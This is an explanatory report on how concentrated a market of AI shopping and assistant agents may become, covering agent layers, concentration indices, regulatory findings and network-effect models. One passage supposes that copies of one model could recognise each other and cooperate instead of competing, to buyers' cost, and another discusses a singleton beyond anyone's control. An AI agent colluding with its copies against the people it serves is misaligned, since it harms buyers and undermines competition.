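# Market structure in an economy of AI agents: network effects, bargaining and the prospect of a single dominant agent

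## What is an economy of AI agents, and what could "dominant" mean?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out tasks, including purchases and negotiations, with little human direction. In an economy of AI agents, agents do much of the searching, negotiating and buying that people and firms now do themselves, often dealing with other agents. Nobody knows yet what market structure this leads to. It could have many competing agents, a few large providers (companies that offer agents to users), or one agent that dominates the rest. Predictions of a single dominant agent are hard to compare because people use "dominant" for at least four different situations.

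### One purchase and the layers behind it

Suppose someone spills red wine on a tablecloth and asks Gemini, Google's AI assistant, how to get the stain out. Gemini recommends a stain remover that Walmart sells. Gemini then "calls up our agent", as Walmart puts it in Constellation Research's *Walmart's agentic commerce vision*, and Walmart's own shopping agent, Sparky, continues the conversation in something like a window inside Gemini. Once the shopper picks the item, Sparky takes over the basket, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door*. The Paypers' *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (2026) reports that the shopper signs in with a Walmart account and pays in Walmart's system, not Google's.

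The two agents in this sale acted for different parties. *The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, 2025) calls an agent that acts for a consumer an assistant agent, and one that acts for a business a service agent. Here, Gemini is the assistant agent and Sparky is the service agent. The person or firm an agent acts for is its principal.

An agent's principal is easy to mistake, because an agent that handles a customer's order may work for the seller. In a UK trial in 2026, an AI agent handled a customer's pizza order at Papa Johns and requested a cardless bank payment for it, the first such purchase in the country. Neely (2026) points out in *The first agent payment was a pizza* that the agent belonged to Papa Johns, which could therefore shape the options that the customer saw.

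Firms compete at four layers of the stain-remover sale. The model is the trained system that generates the text and the choices. The agent is the product that wraps a model in instructions, memory and tools. The agent platform is the service through which agents reach users, tools, merchants or other agents; Sparky's is the Gemini app. The protocol is a shared technical standard that lets agents and services work together. The partnership that Walmart and Google announced in January 2026 is built around Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Teams With Google to Promote ‘Agent-Led Commerce’*.

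A firm can be strong at one layer and absent from another. Google has a product at all four layers. Walmart has an agent, Sparky, but The Keyword describes it as a combination of Walmart's retail data and language models from other companies. In October 2026 Walmart also launched its own platform, the Walmart Agent Gateway, through which ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Muse can search its products and complete purchases. According to KSL's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*, shoppers will be able to set a spending limit for each agent or approve every transaction. Protocols are an unusual case, because every shopping agent in the country could use Google's protocol while Google's own assistant sold nothing.

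### Four meanings of a single dominant agent

Someone who predicts a single dominant agent may mean any of these:

1. One provider has most of the users.
2. Most trade passes through one agent.
3. One model runs behind many nominally separate agents. This is a monoculture.
4. One decision-making agency stands at the highest level of the world order, with nobody able to overrule it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a singleton.

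User share is the easiest of these to observe, through counts of active users or subscribers, or surveys that ask people which assistant they opened last week. But a provider could have nine tenths of all users and still carry almost no commerce, because people also use assistants for things that aren't trade, such as writing emails, fixing code and planning dinner. Even when they use AI to shop, they often buy elsewhere. Some 61 million people in the US begin their shopping research with AI, according to PYMNTS, but when AI had helped with their latest purchase, shoppers still completed it on Amazon's site about 60% of the time. A Walmart executive told WIRED that shoppers who could pay inside ChatGPT completed a purchase at a third of the rate of those whom ChatGPT sent to Walmart's site (the figure appears in Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026)). In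 Halloween week of 2026, third-party AI agents accounted for four rides and about 500 Uber Eats orders out of roughly 320 million, or fewer than two in a million, according to Uber's statement to investors, which Neely cites.

To find out whether most trade passes through one agent, an economist would need records of which agent placed each order and how much money changed hands. Even if one agent did handle most trade, three or four developers could still be competing to supply the models it runs on. The agent's provider might send easy requests to a cheap model from one developer and hard ones to an expensive model from another, and drop either supplier when a better one came along.

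A monoculture is harder to detect, because it doesn't show up in user counts or order records. If twenty shopping agents each had 5% of sales, the market would look fragmented even if eighteen of them ran on the same model. Researchers might suspect a shared model if the eighteen kept making the same mistakes on the same questions, but only supply contracts or disclosures by the providers would confirm it.

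Even a complete monoculture would fall well short of a singleton, because copies of one model work for different principals under different instructions. Two copies may haggle against each other over the price of a used car, and selling the model to everyone doesn't give the seller command over its users. Evidence for a singleton would have to show that no government, company or agent could still refuse its decisions or build a rival to it. A chart of chatbot users is good evidence about user share but close to no evidence about who might end up controlling the world. A singleton need not even be a company or an AI, since a world government would qualify, and Bostrom's argument that AI could produce one rests on a decisive technological lead, not on customers.

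### What makes markets concentrate

Some of the advantages of large firms come from lower costs. A firm has economies of scale if its cost per unit falls as it makes more. A newspaper pays its reporters the same amount whether it prints a thousand copies or a million, so a paper with a larger circulation spends less on reporting per copy.

A direct network effect makes a product more valuable to each user as more people use it. A messaging app, for example, is useless to the only person who has it. A cross-side network effect makes a product more valuable to users on one side of a market as more users join the other side. Diners like a restaurant-booking site that lists many restaurants, and restaurants like one that many diners visit. Data feedback resembles a network effect, but it works by improving the product's quality. Use produces data that improve the product, and the better product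 attracts more use. A map app, for example, detects a traffic jam from the phones of the drivers stuck in it.

Whether a leader keeps its customers depends partly on switching costs, which are the money, time, data or function a user loses by changing provider. Rothschild and colleagues give the example of a woman who stays with a mediocre tax preparer because she would have to explain her finances again to a new one. They expect agents to lower such costs, since an assistant agent could do the explaining. That seems right for changing tax preparers, but it is less obvious for changing the assistant agent itself, which would by then know her finances well.

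Customers can also avoid the choice by multi-homing, which means using several competing providers or platforms at once. Many drivers keep two ride-hailing apps open and take whichever fare comes first. Walmart also planned to multi-home by putting Sparky inside both ChatGPT and Gemini, and in March 2026 it was discussing a similar deal for Anthropic's Claude, according to The Paypers.

If network effects are strong and few people multi-home, a market may tip, meaning that a small lead grows until one product takes most of the market. In home video, for example, as more households bought VHS players, rental shops stocked more VHS tapes and fewer Betamax ones, which gave other households a reason to buy VHS.

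Economists describe where such a process comes to rest as an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing only its own. Everyone in Britain drives on the left, and no driver does better by moving to the right alone. Driving on the right would be just as stable if everyone did it. Markets with strong network effects can have several equilibria in the same way, so the product that wins need not be the best one. (The formal model of tipping belongs with the evidence on whether AI agents have network effects at all.)

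### How to measure concentration

The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. Take each firm's market share as a percentage, square it, and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of countless tiny firms scores close to 0. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, but the shares of the firms behind the leader also affect the score, as two invented markets with the same leader show.

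| | Market A | Market B |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 40% | 40% |
| Followers | two firms with 30% each | twenty firms with 3% each |
| Sum of squares | 1,600 + 900 + 900 | 1,600 + 20 × 9 |
| HHI | 3,400 | 1,780 |

Under the 2023 Merger Guidelines of the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a market with an HHI above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Market A is far above that threshold, and Market B is just below it. The agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. If the leader in Market B bought one of its small rivals, the HHI would rise by 240 points, from 1,780 to 2,020, so the agencies would presume that the deal harms competition.

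The 2010 guidelines set the threshold higher, at 2,500. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson rejected calls to bring those guidelines back or to write new ones, and the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division took the same view, according to Vedder Price's *FTC and DOJ affirm commitment to Biden era merger guidelines*. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a review by lawyers of the third quarter of 2026, still used the 2023 text. A market of five equal firms scores 2,000 and a market of six scores 1,667. Any firm with more than about 42% of a market is enough to put that market above 1,800.

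The index depends on how the market is defined, and this weakness matters a lot for AI agents. In the earlier example of twenty shopping agents with 5% of sales each, the HHI at the agent layer is 20 × 25, or 500, which indicates a very competitive market. At the model layer, where one model runs eighteen of the agents and the other two each run on a model of their own, the HHI for the same sales is 8,100 + 25 + 25, or 8,150. Multi-homing also makes shares harder to measure. If half the population uses two assistants and the other half uses one, the providers' shares of users add up to 150%, so an economist has to count purchases or hours of use instead.

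### Why standard economics may not carry over unchanged

All of these tools come from the study of markets in which people make the choices. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, caution against simply substituting AI agents for people. There is some support for the substitution. Economic theory assumes participants who pursue an objective as well as they can, and developers build agents to do roughly that. Some experiments also find that language models choose as if they maximised expected utility, the textbook description of a rational actor. But other experiments cast doubt on whether the models have stable preferences at all, and the models change so fast that a finding about one generation may not hold for the next. Small differences between agents and people can also grow when many agents respond to one another.

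Their more lasting reasons do not depend on any particular model. People come to market with their own wants, whereas an agent gets its objective from a designer, who sets it imperfectly and so cannot be sure what the agent optimises. Hadfield and Koh compare this to an employment contract, which can never specify what the worker should do in every situation.

An assistant agent can also misjudge what its shopper wants and buy the wrong things. This is bad for the shopper but no worse for the market than an ordinary human mistake. The effect on prices is a larger worry. If millions of agents slightly overrate the same detergent, its price rises even though nobody likes it any better. Hadfield and Koh give two conditions that together prevent this: each consumer is too small to move the price, and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero.

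Copying can undermine independence, because a developer can run one model as a million agents, all with the same weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how the model behaves). If a million agents make independent mistakes, the average mistake is typically a thousandth the size of a single one. If the mistakes have a correlation of 0.1, the average stays at about a third of the size of a single mistake, and adding more agents does not help. So a monoculture could distort prices even if no provider had a large share of users. Hadfield and Koh point to the Flash Crash of 2010, when about $1 trillion of share value vanished in 15 minutes and automated trading probably made the fall worse. This is only an analogy, since those programs were not copies of one model.

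Misreading can also cancel agents' main advantage, their ability to search many options with little effort. An earlier version of Hadfield and Koh's chapter describes a model by the economist Liang, in which AI "clones" of people look for good matches among an unlimited number of other clones. Each clone represents its person with small errors. When a good match depends on enough different traits, people do better by meeting just two others in person. The model doesn't estimate how real shopping agents perform, and its result is more relevant to hiring someone, which involves many traits, than to buying stain remover, which involves very few. Banks are already deciding who pays when an agent gets something wrong. According to Neely, Wells Fargo holds customers liable for everything their agent does, at least until the bank is told otherwise.

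Agents may also have strategies that people lack. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose once whether to cooperate or betray the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, so standard theory predicts that both will betray. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2004 result by Tennenholtz that changes this prediction when the players are programs that can read each other's code. Each can follow the rule "cooperate if the other program is identical to mine, and otherwise betray". Neither gains by switching to a different program, because the other would then betray it, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Copies of one model are about as close to identical programs as a real market could get, and buyers are worse off when sellers cooperate instead of competing. But an agent would need proof of what its counterpart was running, and the leading developers keep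 their weights secret.

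## How concentrated is the market for AI agents now?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the world market for AI agents in May 2026, according to *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), an opinion on competition among AI agents from France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence. That figure is a share of the people who use AI assistants. Competition is much stronger among the models behind those assistants, where prices have roughly halved every year and developers rarely stay ahead for more than a few months.

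### What the French authority counted

The Autorité de la concurrence opened its inquiry in January 2026 on its own initiative. About forty companies and other bodies answered its public consultation, and in June it heard Google, OpenAI and the online retailer Cdiscount, among others. Its opinion is advisory. The authority accused no company of breaking competition law, and it excluded the relationship between AI agents and search engines from its scope.

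The authority began by asking about "conversational agents", commonly called chatbots, and ended with an opinion on "AI agents". At the time, French shoppers could get product recommendations from an assistant but could not yet have one buy for them. The 84% therefore mostly reflects how many people chat with an assistant rather than how much they buy through one.

The authority took the number from an article on the French news site 01net, which drew on data from Sensor Tower, a company that tracks the use of apps and websites. Sensor Tower bases its market shares on unique users across mobile apps and the web, according to its own summary of the data, *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026). Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) gives each assistant's share at the end of May, which determines its contribution to the HHI.

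| Assistant | Monthly users | Share of users | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | over 1.1 billion | 46.4% | 2,153 |
| Gemini (Google) | 662 million | 27.7% | 767 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 245 million | 10.3% | 106 |
| Sum | | 84.4% | 3,026 |

Even without the split, 84% would be enough to call the market highly concentrated under the US merger guidelines, which draw the line at 1,800. Three equal firms would have 28% each, and 3 × 28² is 2,352. Any other split gives more. If the three shares differ from 28 by a, b and c, the sum of their squares is

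(28 + a)² + (28 + b)² + (28 + c)² = 2,352 + 56(a + b + c) + a² + b² + c²

The total stays at 84, so the differences must add up to zero and the middle term disappears. That leaves 2,352 plus three squares, none of which can be negative.

Each of the smaller assistants had less than 5% of users, according to Tech Digest's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% as AI competition intensifies*, so together they can add at most about 75 points. That puts the full index between 3,026 and about 3,102. ChatGPT's share alone puts the index above 1,800.

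### Why a share of users is weak proof of market power

A firm has market power if it can profitably raise its prices or lower its quality. A high HHI is a good reason to look for market power, but it doesn't establish that any firm has it. The market definition here is also loose.

A count based on apps and websites probably misses a lot of agent use. Meta offers its assistant inside WhatsApp, and many companies use Claude through an API, which lets their own software call the model directly. Market shares among agents also differ from market shares among the models they run on. Perplexity competes with Claude for users, but the Autorité de la concurrence notes that Perplexity also offers Anthropic's models in its own product. Amazon's shopping assistant has used Claude too. Some of the users outside the 84% may therefore be using a model from one of the big three.

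The ranking of AI assistants depends on the unit of measurement. Huang reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, a Chinese assistant with under 5% of users, accounted for nearly 90% of the time people spent in AI assistant apps in the first quarter of 2026. Claude drops out of the top three when ranked by time spent. One likely reason is that the time figure covers only apps, whereas Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* attributes much of Claude's growth to its website.

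ChatGPT's lead also looks larger when measured by time spent rather than number of users. Its users average about 215 minutes a month, compared with 120 for Claude's and 100 for Gemini's. Multiplying those averages by the user counts gives ChatGPT about 71% of the time people spend with the three leaders, compared with 55% of their users. This estimate is rough because the averages may not cover exactly the same people as the counts.

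The market shares also probably count some people more than once. Dividing each assistant's users by its share gives a total of about 2.4 billion in all three cases. That total is probably the sum of every assistant's users, so someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini counts twice. People who use several assistants seem to be common. The Autorité de la concurrence found that consumers and companies often multi-home, meaning they use more than one agent, partly because the basic versions are free and different agents suit different jobs. An assistant can lose these users more easily because they already have an alternative.

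Most of these users also pay nothing. In March 2026 OpenAI claimed more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million subscribers, or about one subscriber for every eighteen users. Each question from a free user costs the provider money, which it hopes to earn back later from subscriptions or advertising. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. Whether it can keep adding them without losing users to rivals is a better test of its market power than its market share. Perplexity gave up its own advertising trials because it feared losing its users' trust, which suggests it thought they could leave.

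People left ChatGPT in March 2026, at least for a while, after OpenAI made an agreement with the US Department of War and Anthropic declined one. US uninstalls of ChatGPT peaked at roughly 200% above their average. Many of these users appeared to move to Claude, which had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from 1 to 5 March, according to Huang. Claude's share of US users rose from 4.4% to nearly 14% in the year to May. So a large number of people can switch within days if they have a reason to. But ChatGPT has led daily downloads since 5 March, and its app passed a billion monthly users in May. It has lost share but kept gaining users because the market is growing quickly.

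### How much shopping these assistants influence

Assistants still send shops few customers, which limits how much the leaders' large share of users matters to shops. Less than 5% of the traffic to French shopping sites comes from AI agents. If the three leaders' share of that traffic matched their share of users, they would supply at most about 4% of visits. According to Huang, generative AI's share of traffic has risen above 1.5% at Walmart and Target, which both work with AI assistants, but is lower at Amazon because it gives outside crawlers only limited access. The Autorité de la concurrence's *AI agents*, the English summary of its opinion, forecasts that agents could bring in 20% to 25% of French shopping traffic by 2030. At that level, the choice of which shops to mention would be worth a lot of money.

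The authority tested how agents make that choice now. Its staff put 350 questions from imaginary buyers to ChatGPT and Gemini about electronics, household appliances, accommodation and transport. They then asked 200 follow-up questions, on electronics and appliances only, to get specific offers with prices. The staff sent the questions through the two companies' APIs and recorded which websites each agent consulted and which it cited.

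The two agents relied on quite different sources, according to a report on the results in the trade publication PPC Land. ChatGPT consulted the discussion site Reddit for 87.4% of the opening questions but cited it in only 1.0% of its answers. Gemini's most frequent source for those questions was YouTube, at 19.4%. For the follow-up questions, Gemini consulted the price-comparison site Idealo 87.0% of the time and Cdiscount 62.5%, far more often than ChatGPT consulted any site.

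A shop that sells through Cdiscount may thus do well in Gemini's answers and hardly appear in ChatGPT's. If its customers move from Gemini to ChatGPT, it could lose sales even if it changed nothing. The citations won't help it much either, since ChatGPT rarely cites the site it consults most. However, the agents' sources are much less concentrated than the agents themselves. The ten sites the agents visited most accounted for only 24% of all their visits.

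The authority tested only two agents, over ten days in May 2026, and warned that the results have no statistical significance. Answers through an API may also differ from those in the consumer apps.

### Easy to start, hard to grow

The Autorité de la concurrence argues that launching an agent is fairly easy and that the serious obstacles come when its provider tries to grow. Instead of training a model, a new provider can rent one through an API or run an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to use. Amazon's cloud service offers more than 100 models from several developers, and Google's offers more than 200.

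A provider that rents a model depends on a supplier that controls the model's price, updates and performance, and often sells a competing agent. Some suppliers forbid customers from using a model's output to build a rival model. Governments can also restrict access. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off non-Americans from two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and lifted the restriction a few weeks later. A provider can protect itself by using several models or an open-weight one, although the authority doubts that open-weight models will always be competitive.

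Growth is harder, mainly because a provider has to reach users. Google, Microsoft and Meta can put their agents inside products that billions of people already use. People who try a rival may also miss the history their old assistant stored. More use also produces more data for improving an agent. The authority considers this data barrier especially high for general-purpose and news agents, but lower for business agents, because a company's own files can matter more than the provider's usage data.

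Running costs are a less obvious obstacle. The authority cites a study in which the consultancy EY put the cost of a single AI response at 4 cents in 2023 and the average cost of a complex task organised by an agent at $1.20 in 2026, thirty times as much. These costs grow with use, so they favour companies that can afford to serve hundreds of millions of people for free while waiting for revenue.

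OpenAI and Anthropic grew despite not controlling the whole chain from chips to customers. Being first helped OpenAI win users. Anthropic sold Claude through many channels, including the workplace chat service Slack, Microsoft's office software and the large cloud platforms. Their success is good evidence that a newcomer can overcome these barriers, but both relied on other companies. Anthropic gets computing power from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and SpaceX, several of which sell their own agents.

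The authority thinks the market for shopping by agent may still be open to newcomers, because no company controls it yet. Its growth also depends on shoppers, who may not want agents to buy for them. In a survey by France's e-commerce federation, which the authority cites, the most common objection was wanting to keep full control, at 57%.

The authority made six recommendations:

1. Governments should enforce the existing rules fully, try guidelines before new legislation, and make any new rules at EU level.
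2. Competition authorities should watch large technology companies' investments in rival agent developers and partnerships with them. They should also check whether users can really choose an alternative to the built-in agent, and how agents rank or recommend services.
3. Agent providers should have fair access to distribution, especially the cloud marketplaces that sell access to models. The European Commission should consider bringing those marketplaces under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU law that puts special duties on the largest platforms.
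4. Public bodies should help users compare agents and make informed choices, enforce consumer law, test agents technically and coordinate with one another.
5. Companies should let rival agents connect to their services, and let users change agents without a significant loss of information or functions.
6. Standards for shopping by agent should be open, and no dominant company should control them.

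None of these would directly reduce any company's market share. Most aim to ensure that users can still leave and that rivals can still reach those users, which fits the authority's view that growth is the bottleneck.

### Competition among models

The number of firms developing language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, according to the OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*. The number of active models rose from 22 to 453 over the same period.

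Counting developers is a crude way to measure competition, because most of the 47 could be irrelevant. So the OECD also looked at the "AI economic frontier", the best performance a customer can get at each price. A model is on the frontier if nobody offers the same quality for less. The number of developers with a model there has risen from 2 to 8 over three years, and a model usually stays for only a few months. The OECD cites *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a 2025 paper by Demirer and colleagues, for the finding that this turnover affects both established technology companies and specialist AI firms.

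Prices have dropped quickly too. The OECD's index of what customers pay for models in the cloud fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, an average fall of about half each year. The index is adjusted for quality, so a better model at the same price counts as a price cut. A supplier with a secure monopoly would have little reason to cut prices so far.

Cheaper tokens don't necessarily make agents cheaper to use, however. Developers bill for their models by the token, a small chunk of text, and the Autorité de la concurrence cites research suggesting that an agent's task can use up to 1,000 times as many tokens as an ordinary one. At a fifth of the old price per token, a task that used 1,000 times as many tokens would still cost 200 times as much as an ordinary one did before.

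Eight firms are on the frontier, but much of the contest for the best model is among three. A mediocre model can be on the frontier if nobody sells the same quality for less. When the French authority looked at a ranking by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in July 2026, it found Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at the top, the same three companies that have 84% of the users. According to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which the authority also cites, OpenAI had a clear lead in early 2023, but the others have since narrowed it.

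Open-weight models put competitive pressure on all three. The authority found that they still perform worse overall, but that the best come close to the leading proprietary models and often beat older versions of them. A provider that can accept the quality of an older proprietary model therefore has an alternative if its supplier raises prices. The OECD also says that open models lower the cost of entry and restrain prices.

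The OECD still expects the risks to competition to grow, mostly because of the markets that supply model developers and those that use their models. Three companies had 74% of the world's cloud market in 2023, and Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the chips that most developers use to train and run models. The five largest US technology companies spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and expected to spend $660 billion in 2026, which few of the 47 model developers could match. The OECD also worries that one product could come to dominate some uses. It acknowledges that data on market shares are hard to get, so its evidence is stronger on what firms offer than on what customers choose.

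### The case against early intervention

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a non-profit research centre, used the French consultation to warn regulators against treating AI as a repeat of search engines and social media. It thinks network effects are weaker for models than for earlier platforms and that proprietary data matter less than regulators feared. It also argues that AI has too many different uses for one product to win all of them. It says market shares can understate competition where products improve quickly, so regulators should look at investment, innovation and whether new firms can raise money.

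The best evidence that the market is becoming less concentrated is ChatGPT's falling share of worldwide chatbot traffic, which went from about 86% between April 2024 and March 2025 to about 65% in January 2026. On the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which sums the squares of firms' market shares, ChatGPT's contribution alone would fall from 7,396 points to 4,225. The two traffic figures may come from different trackers, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but Sensor Tower's count of users also suggests that ChatGPT's share fell.

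ICLE says that large platforms have no decisive structural advantage, but it also attributes ChatGPT's decline partly to competition from Gemini. According to Huang, Gemini owes its growth partly to its place on Android phones and in Google's other services. A market in which Google takes share from OpenAI is more competitive than one in which OpenAI has 86%, but it does little to show that established giants are weak.

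ICLE's counterexample is Meta AI, whose share was below 1% in January 2026 even though Meta had built it into WhatsApp. But the word "traffic" suggests that the trackers count visits to chatbot sites. If so, the low share is weaker evidence for ICLE's point, because the trackers would miss people who use Meta AI inside WhatsApp.

Its argument that the rules are uneven is stronger. The DMA can cover an AI feature that Google adds to one of its regulated services, while a standalone assistant may escape the law however large it becomes. A regulator who worried only about the old technology giants could therefore restrain ChatGPT's challengers but not ChatGPT itself. ICLE sees a danger in acting too late as well as too early, and the French authority prefers to use existing law and guidelines, so their positions are closer than their tone suggests.

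### How contested models and concentrated users can coexist

Models and assistants have different customers. A company that buys a model through an API can compare prices, test several models on the same task and, if it has planned for this, send its requests to another supplier. An ordinary person opens the assistant already on their phone. A price cut or a better benchmark score can therefore win a lot of business from companies that buy models and go almost unnoticed by people who use assistants.

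If the best model keeps changing every few months, no rival stays ahead long enough to take most of the market, so the turnover also helps the most popular assistant keep its users. Suppose a rival's model is better for three months, and 2% of the most popular assistant's users switch each month. That assistant will have lost about 6% of its users by the time it catches up, and some of them may come back.

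People also have little reason to go to the trouble of switching assistants when the top few give roughly equally good answers. The Autorité de la concurrence expects that as models become more alike, competition will shift towards features, connections to other services and the quality of the whole product. A company with many users and a weak model can often rent a better model, as Amazon did. A developer with an excellent model and no users has a harder problem, because it has to persuade people one at a time or make a deal with a company that already has them.

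If market power develops in these conditions, falling model prices may not reveal it. The provider could keep its basic service free while showing more advertisements or charging shops for a place in its recommendations. Token prices could keep halving every year while shops paid more and more to reach the same customers.

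## Do AI agents have network effects?

AI agents probably have some network effects, but there is little evidence that they are strong enough to tip a market. Much of what keeps people with one assistant is a switching cost, such as losing its memory of their past requests. Switching costs help every provider keep its existing customers, whereas a network effect also gives new customers a reason to choose the largest provider. With high switching costs alone, five providers could each hold a fifth of the market for years, but a strong enough network effect would eventually give most of it to one of them.

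### How expectations can create a monopoly

The standard model comes from Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*. Their buyers have to choose a product before they know how many other people will choose it. A buyer will pay up to

r + v(yᵉ)

where r is what the product would be worth to that buyer if nobody else used it, yᵉ is the number of users the buyer expects, and v is the value those users add. Each extra user adds something, but less than the one before. Buyers pick the product that gives them the most value above its price, and buy nothing if every product costs more than it is worth to them. An outcome is a fulfilled-expectations equilibrium if each product ends up with exactly as many users as buyers expected.

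A small game shows why there can be several such equilibria. Suppose six buyers are deciding whether to join an agent platform. On its own, the platform is worth 1 to the first buyer, 2 to the second, and so on up to 6. Everyone who joins adds 2 to its value for each member, and joining costs 8.5. If N people join, a member's payoff is

own value + 2N − 8.5

All six expect the same N, and each joins if the payoff would be at least zero.

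| Number everyone expects | Who joins | Number who join |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nobody | 0 |
| 1 | nobody | 0 |
| 2 | buyers 5 and 6 | 2 |
| 3 | buyers 3 to 6 | 4 |
| 4, 5 or 6 | everybody | 6 |

Expecting 0, 2 or 6 members is self-fulfilling, but 2 is a tipping point. If the buyers expect 1 member, nobody joins, but if they expect 3, four join, and the other two follow once they see four members. All six buyers would be better off if everybody joined, but even the keenest would lose 0.5 by joining alone.

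The game can tip because the network effect is large compared with the differences between buyers. The buyers' own values are 1 apart and each expected member adds 2, so expecting one more member brings in about two more buyers, and any error in expectations grows. If each member added only 0.5, expecting one more would bring in about half a buyer, so errors would shrink and about the same number would join whatever the buyers expected at first.

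Buyers' expectations can also decide whether a market has one seller or two, even when the products and costs stay the same. In an invented example, two firms have no production costs, and the keenest buyer would pay 10 for a product with no other users. A network of 8 users adds 14 to what every buyer will pay, and a network of 15 adds 20. In Katz and Shapiro's model, the price a firm can charge is 10, plus the value of its expected network, minus the total number of units both firms sell. If buyers expect two equal firms, each sells 8 units at a price of 10 + 14 − 16, or 8. If they expect only the first firm to have users, it sells 15 units at a price of 10 + 20 − 15, or 15. The second firm could then attract buyers only at a price of 10 + 0 − 15, or −5, so it sells nothing.

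If the two products are compatible, neither firm can end up with a monopoly. A user of either product benefits from the users of both, and Katz and Shapiro prove that in the only equilibrium the firms are the same size. In the invented case, they would together sell more than 20 units. Katz and Shapiro also find that firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility, even when society would gain from it, while firms with small networks tend to favour it. But Economides (1995), in *Network Externalities, Complementarities, and Invitations to Enter*, shows that if the network effect is strong enough, a market leader may want to invite competitors in and license its technology to them for free, because buyers will pay more if they expect high total sales.

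### How chance can pick the winner

Katz and Shapiro's model doesn't explain which of several equilibria a market will reach. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, shows how early accidents can determine the outcome. In his model, two technologies, A and B, compete for customers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of the customers prefer A and half prefer B. Each customer chooses once, never switches, and benefits from everyone who has already made the same choice.

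Suppose one group of customers gets a value of 10 from technology A and 6.5 from technology B, a second group gets the reverse, and each earlier customer of a technology adds 1 to its value. While neither technology is more than 3 customers ahead, people follow their own taste, so each new customer is equally likely to move the lead by one in either direction. Once B is 4 ahead, even people who prefer A choose B, so B gets every later customer. On average, it takes only 16 customers for one technology to reach a lead of 4. Which one gets there first is a matter of chance, and a small tax or subsidy afterwards won't change the result.

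Stronger tastes delay lock-in but don't prevent it. If the gap in taste were 35.5 instead of 3.5, one technology would need a lead of 36, which takes 1,296 customers on average. A limit on the network effect can prevent lock-in. If earlier customers could never add more than 3 to a product's value, no lead would outweigh a taste gap of 3.5, and both technologies would survive. Arthur notes that technologies can share the market when their returns level off like this. So for AI agents, it matters both whether more users add value and how soon that benefit runs out.

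Two of Arthur's assumptions fit AI agents badly. He assumes that customers never switch, but a chatbot user can try another the same day. He also assumes that nobody owns the technologies or sets their prices, but AI companies do both. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that ownership and contracts can solve many supposed network problems. For example, the owner of a better but less popular product can pay early customers to join, as OpenAI in effect does when it answers free users' questions at a loss.

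### More merchants and tools

The most obvious way for a shopping agent to dominate the market is through a cross-side network effect between shoppers and merchants, or between users and the makers of software tools. But this effect favours the biggest platform only if merchants join it and not the smaller ones. In Katz and Shapiro's contrasting example, more record players meant a bigger supply of records, but every brand could play the records, so no single brand gained an advantage.

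Walmart's gateway serves ChatGPT, Gemini and Muse, so Walmart's presence gives none of them an advantage over the others. Once a shop has built such a gateway, adding another agent probably costs little. But a small shop with no software team might still connect only to the platform with the most customers, and one retailer's policy is weak evidence about the rest.

Some agents can also buy from shops that never signed up to work with them. Hadfield and Koh mention OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, which used a web browser as a person does, by typing, clicking and scrolling. Shops can try to block agents like this, and established platforms have good reason to do so.

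The benefit of more merchants also levels off. Someone who wants a stain remover gains a lot from a second shop and almost nothing from the two-hundredth. The benefit of more tools may level off later, since a person might badly need one unusual tool. But a rival platform mainly needs to cover what most people want, which it can do with far fewer merchants than the leader has.

### What agents learn from their users

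Data feedback can produce either a network effect or a switching cost, depending on whom the learning benefits. *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) distinguishes learning across users from learning about one user. Google Maps traffic forecasts come from learning across users. A Nest thermostat mostly learns about one household, so its owner gains little when a stranger buys one. Ribera Martinez (2026) defines the terms more strictly, calling all gains from data "learning effects" and reserving "network effect" for value that comes from other people.

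Like the thermostat, an assistant that stores a user's shoe size, allergies and dislike of morning flights serves that user better, but not anyone else. Connections to a calendar, an email account or a shop login take time to set up again with another provider, but they don't become more useful when other people set up theirs. Hagiu and Wright show that this kind of learning creates a switching cost that grows with use. That cost helps a provider keep each customer, whether it has a thousand customers or a billion.

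Learning across users could tip a market toward a single firm. In Hagiu and Wright's model, an incumbent and an entrant compete on price in every period, and a product improves with the number of customers it has served, up to a limit. When learning is only across users, the firm that wins one period wins all the later ones, but that firm need not be the one that starts with more data. Suppose an incumbent's agent is worth 10 to each user and has nothing left to learn, while an entrant's agent is worth 8 now but will be worth 13 after one period with customers. The entrant has to undercut the incumbent by 2 for one period, but can then charge 3 more than the incumbent in every later period. The entrant will accept those terms if it can raise the money to fund the first period.

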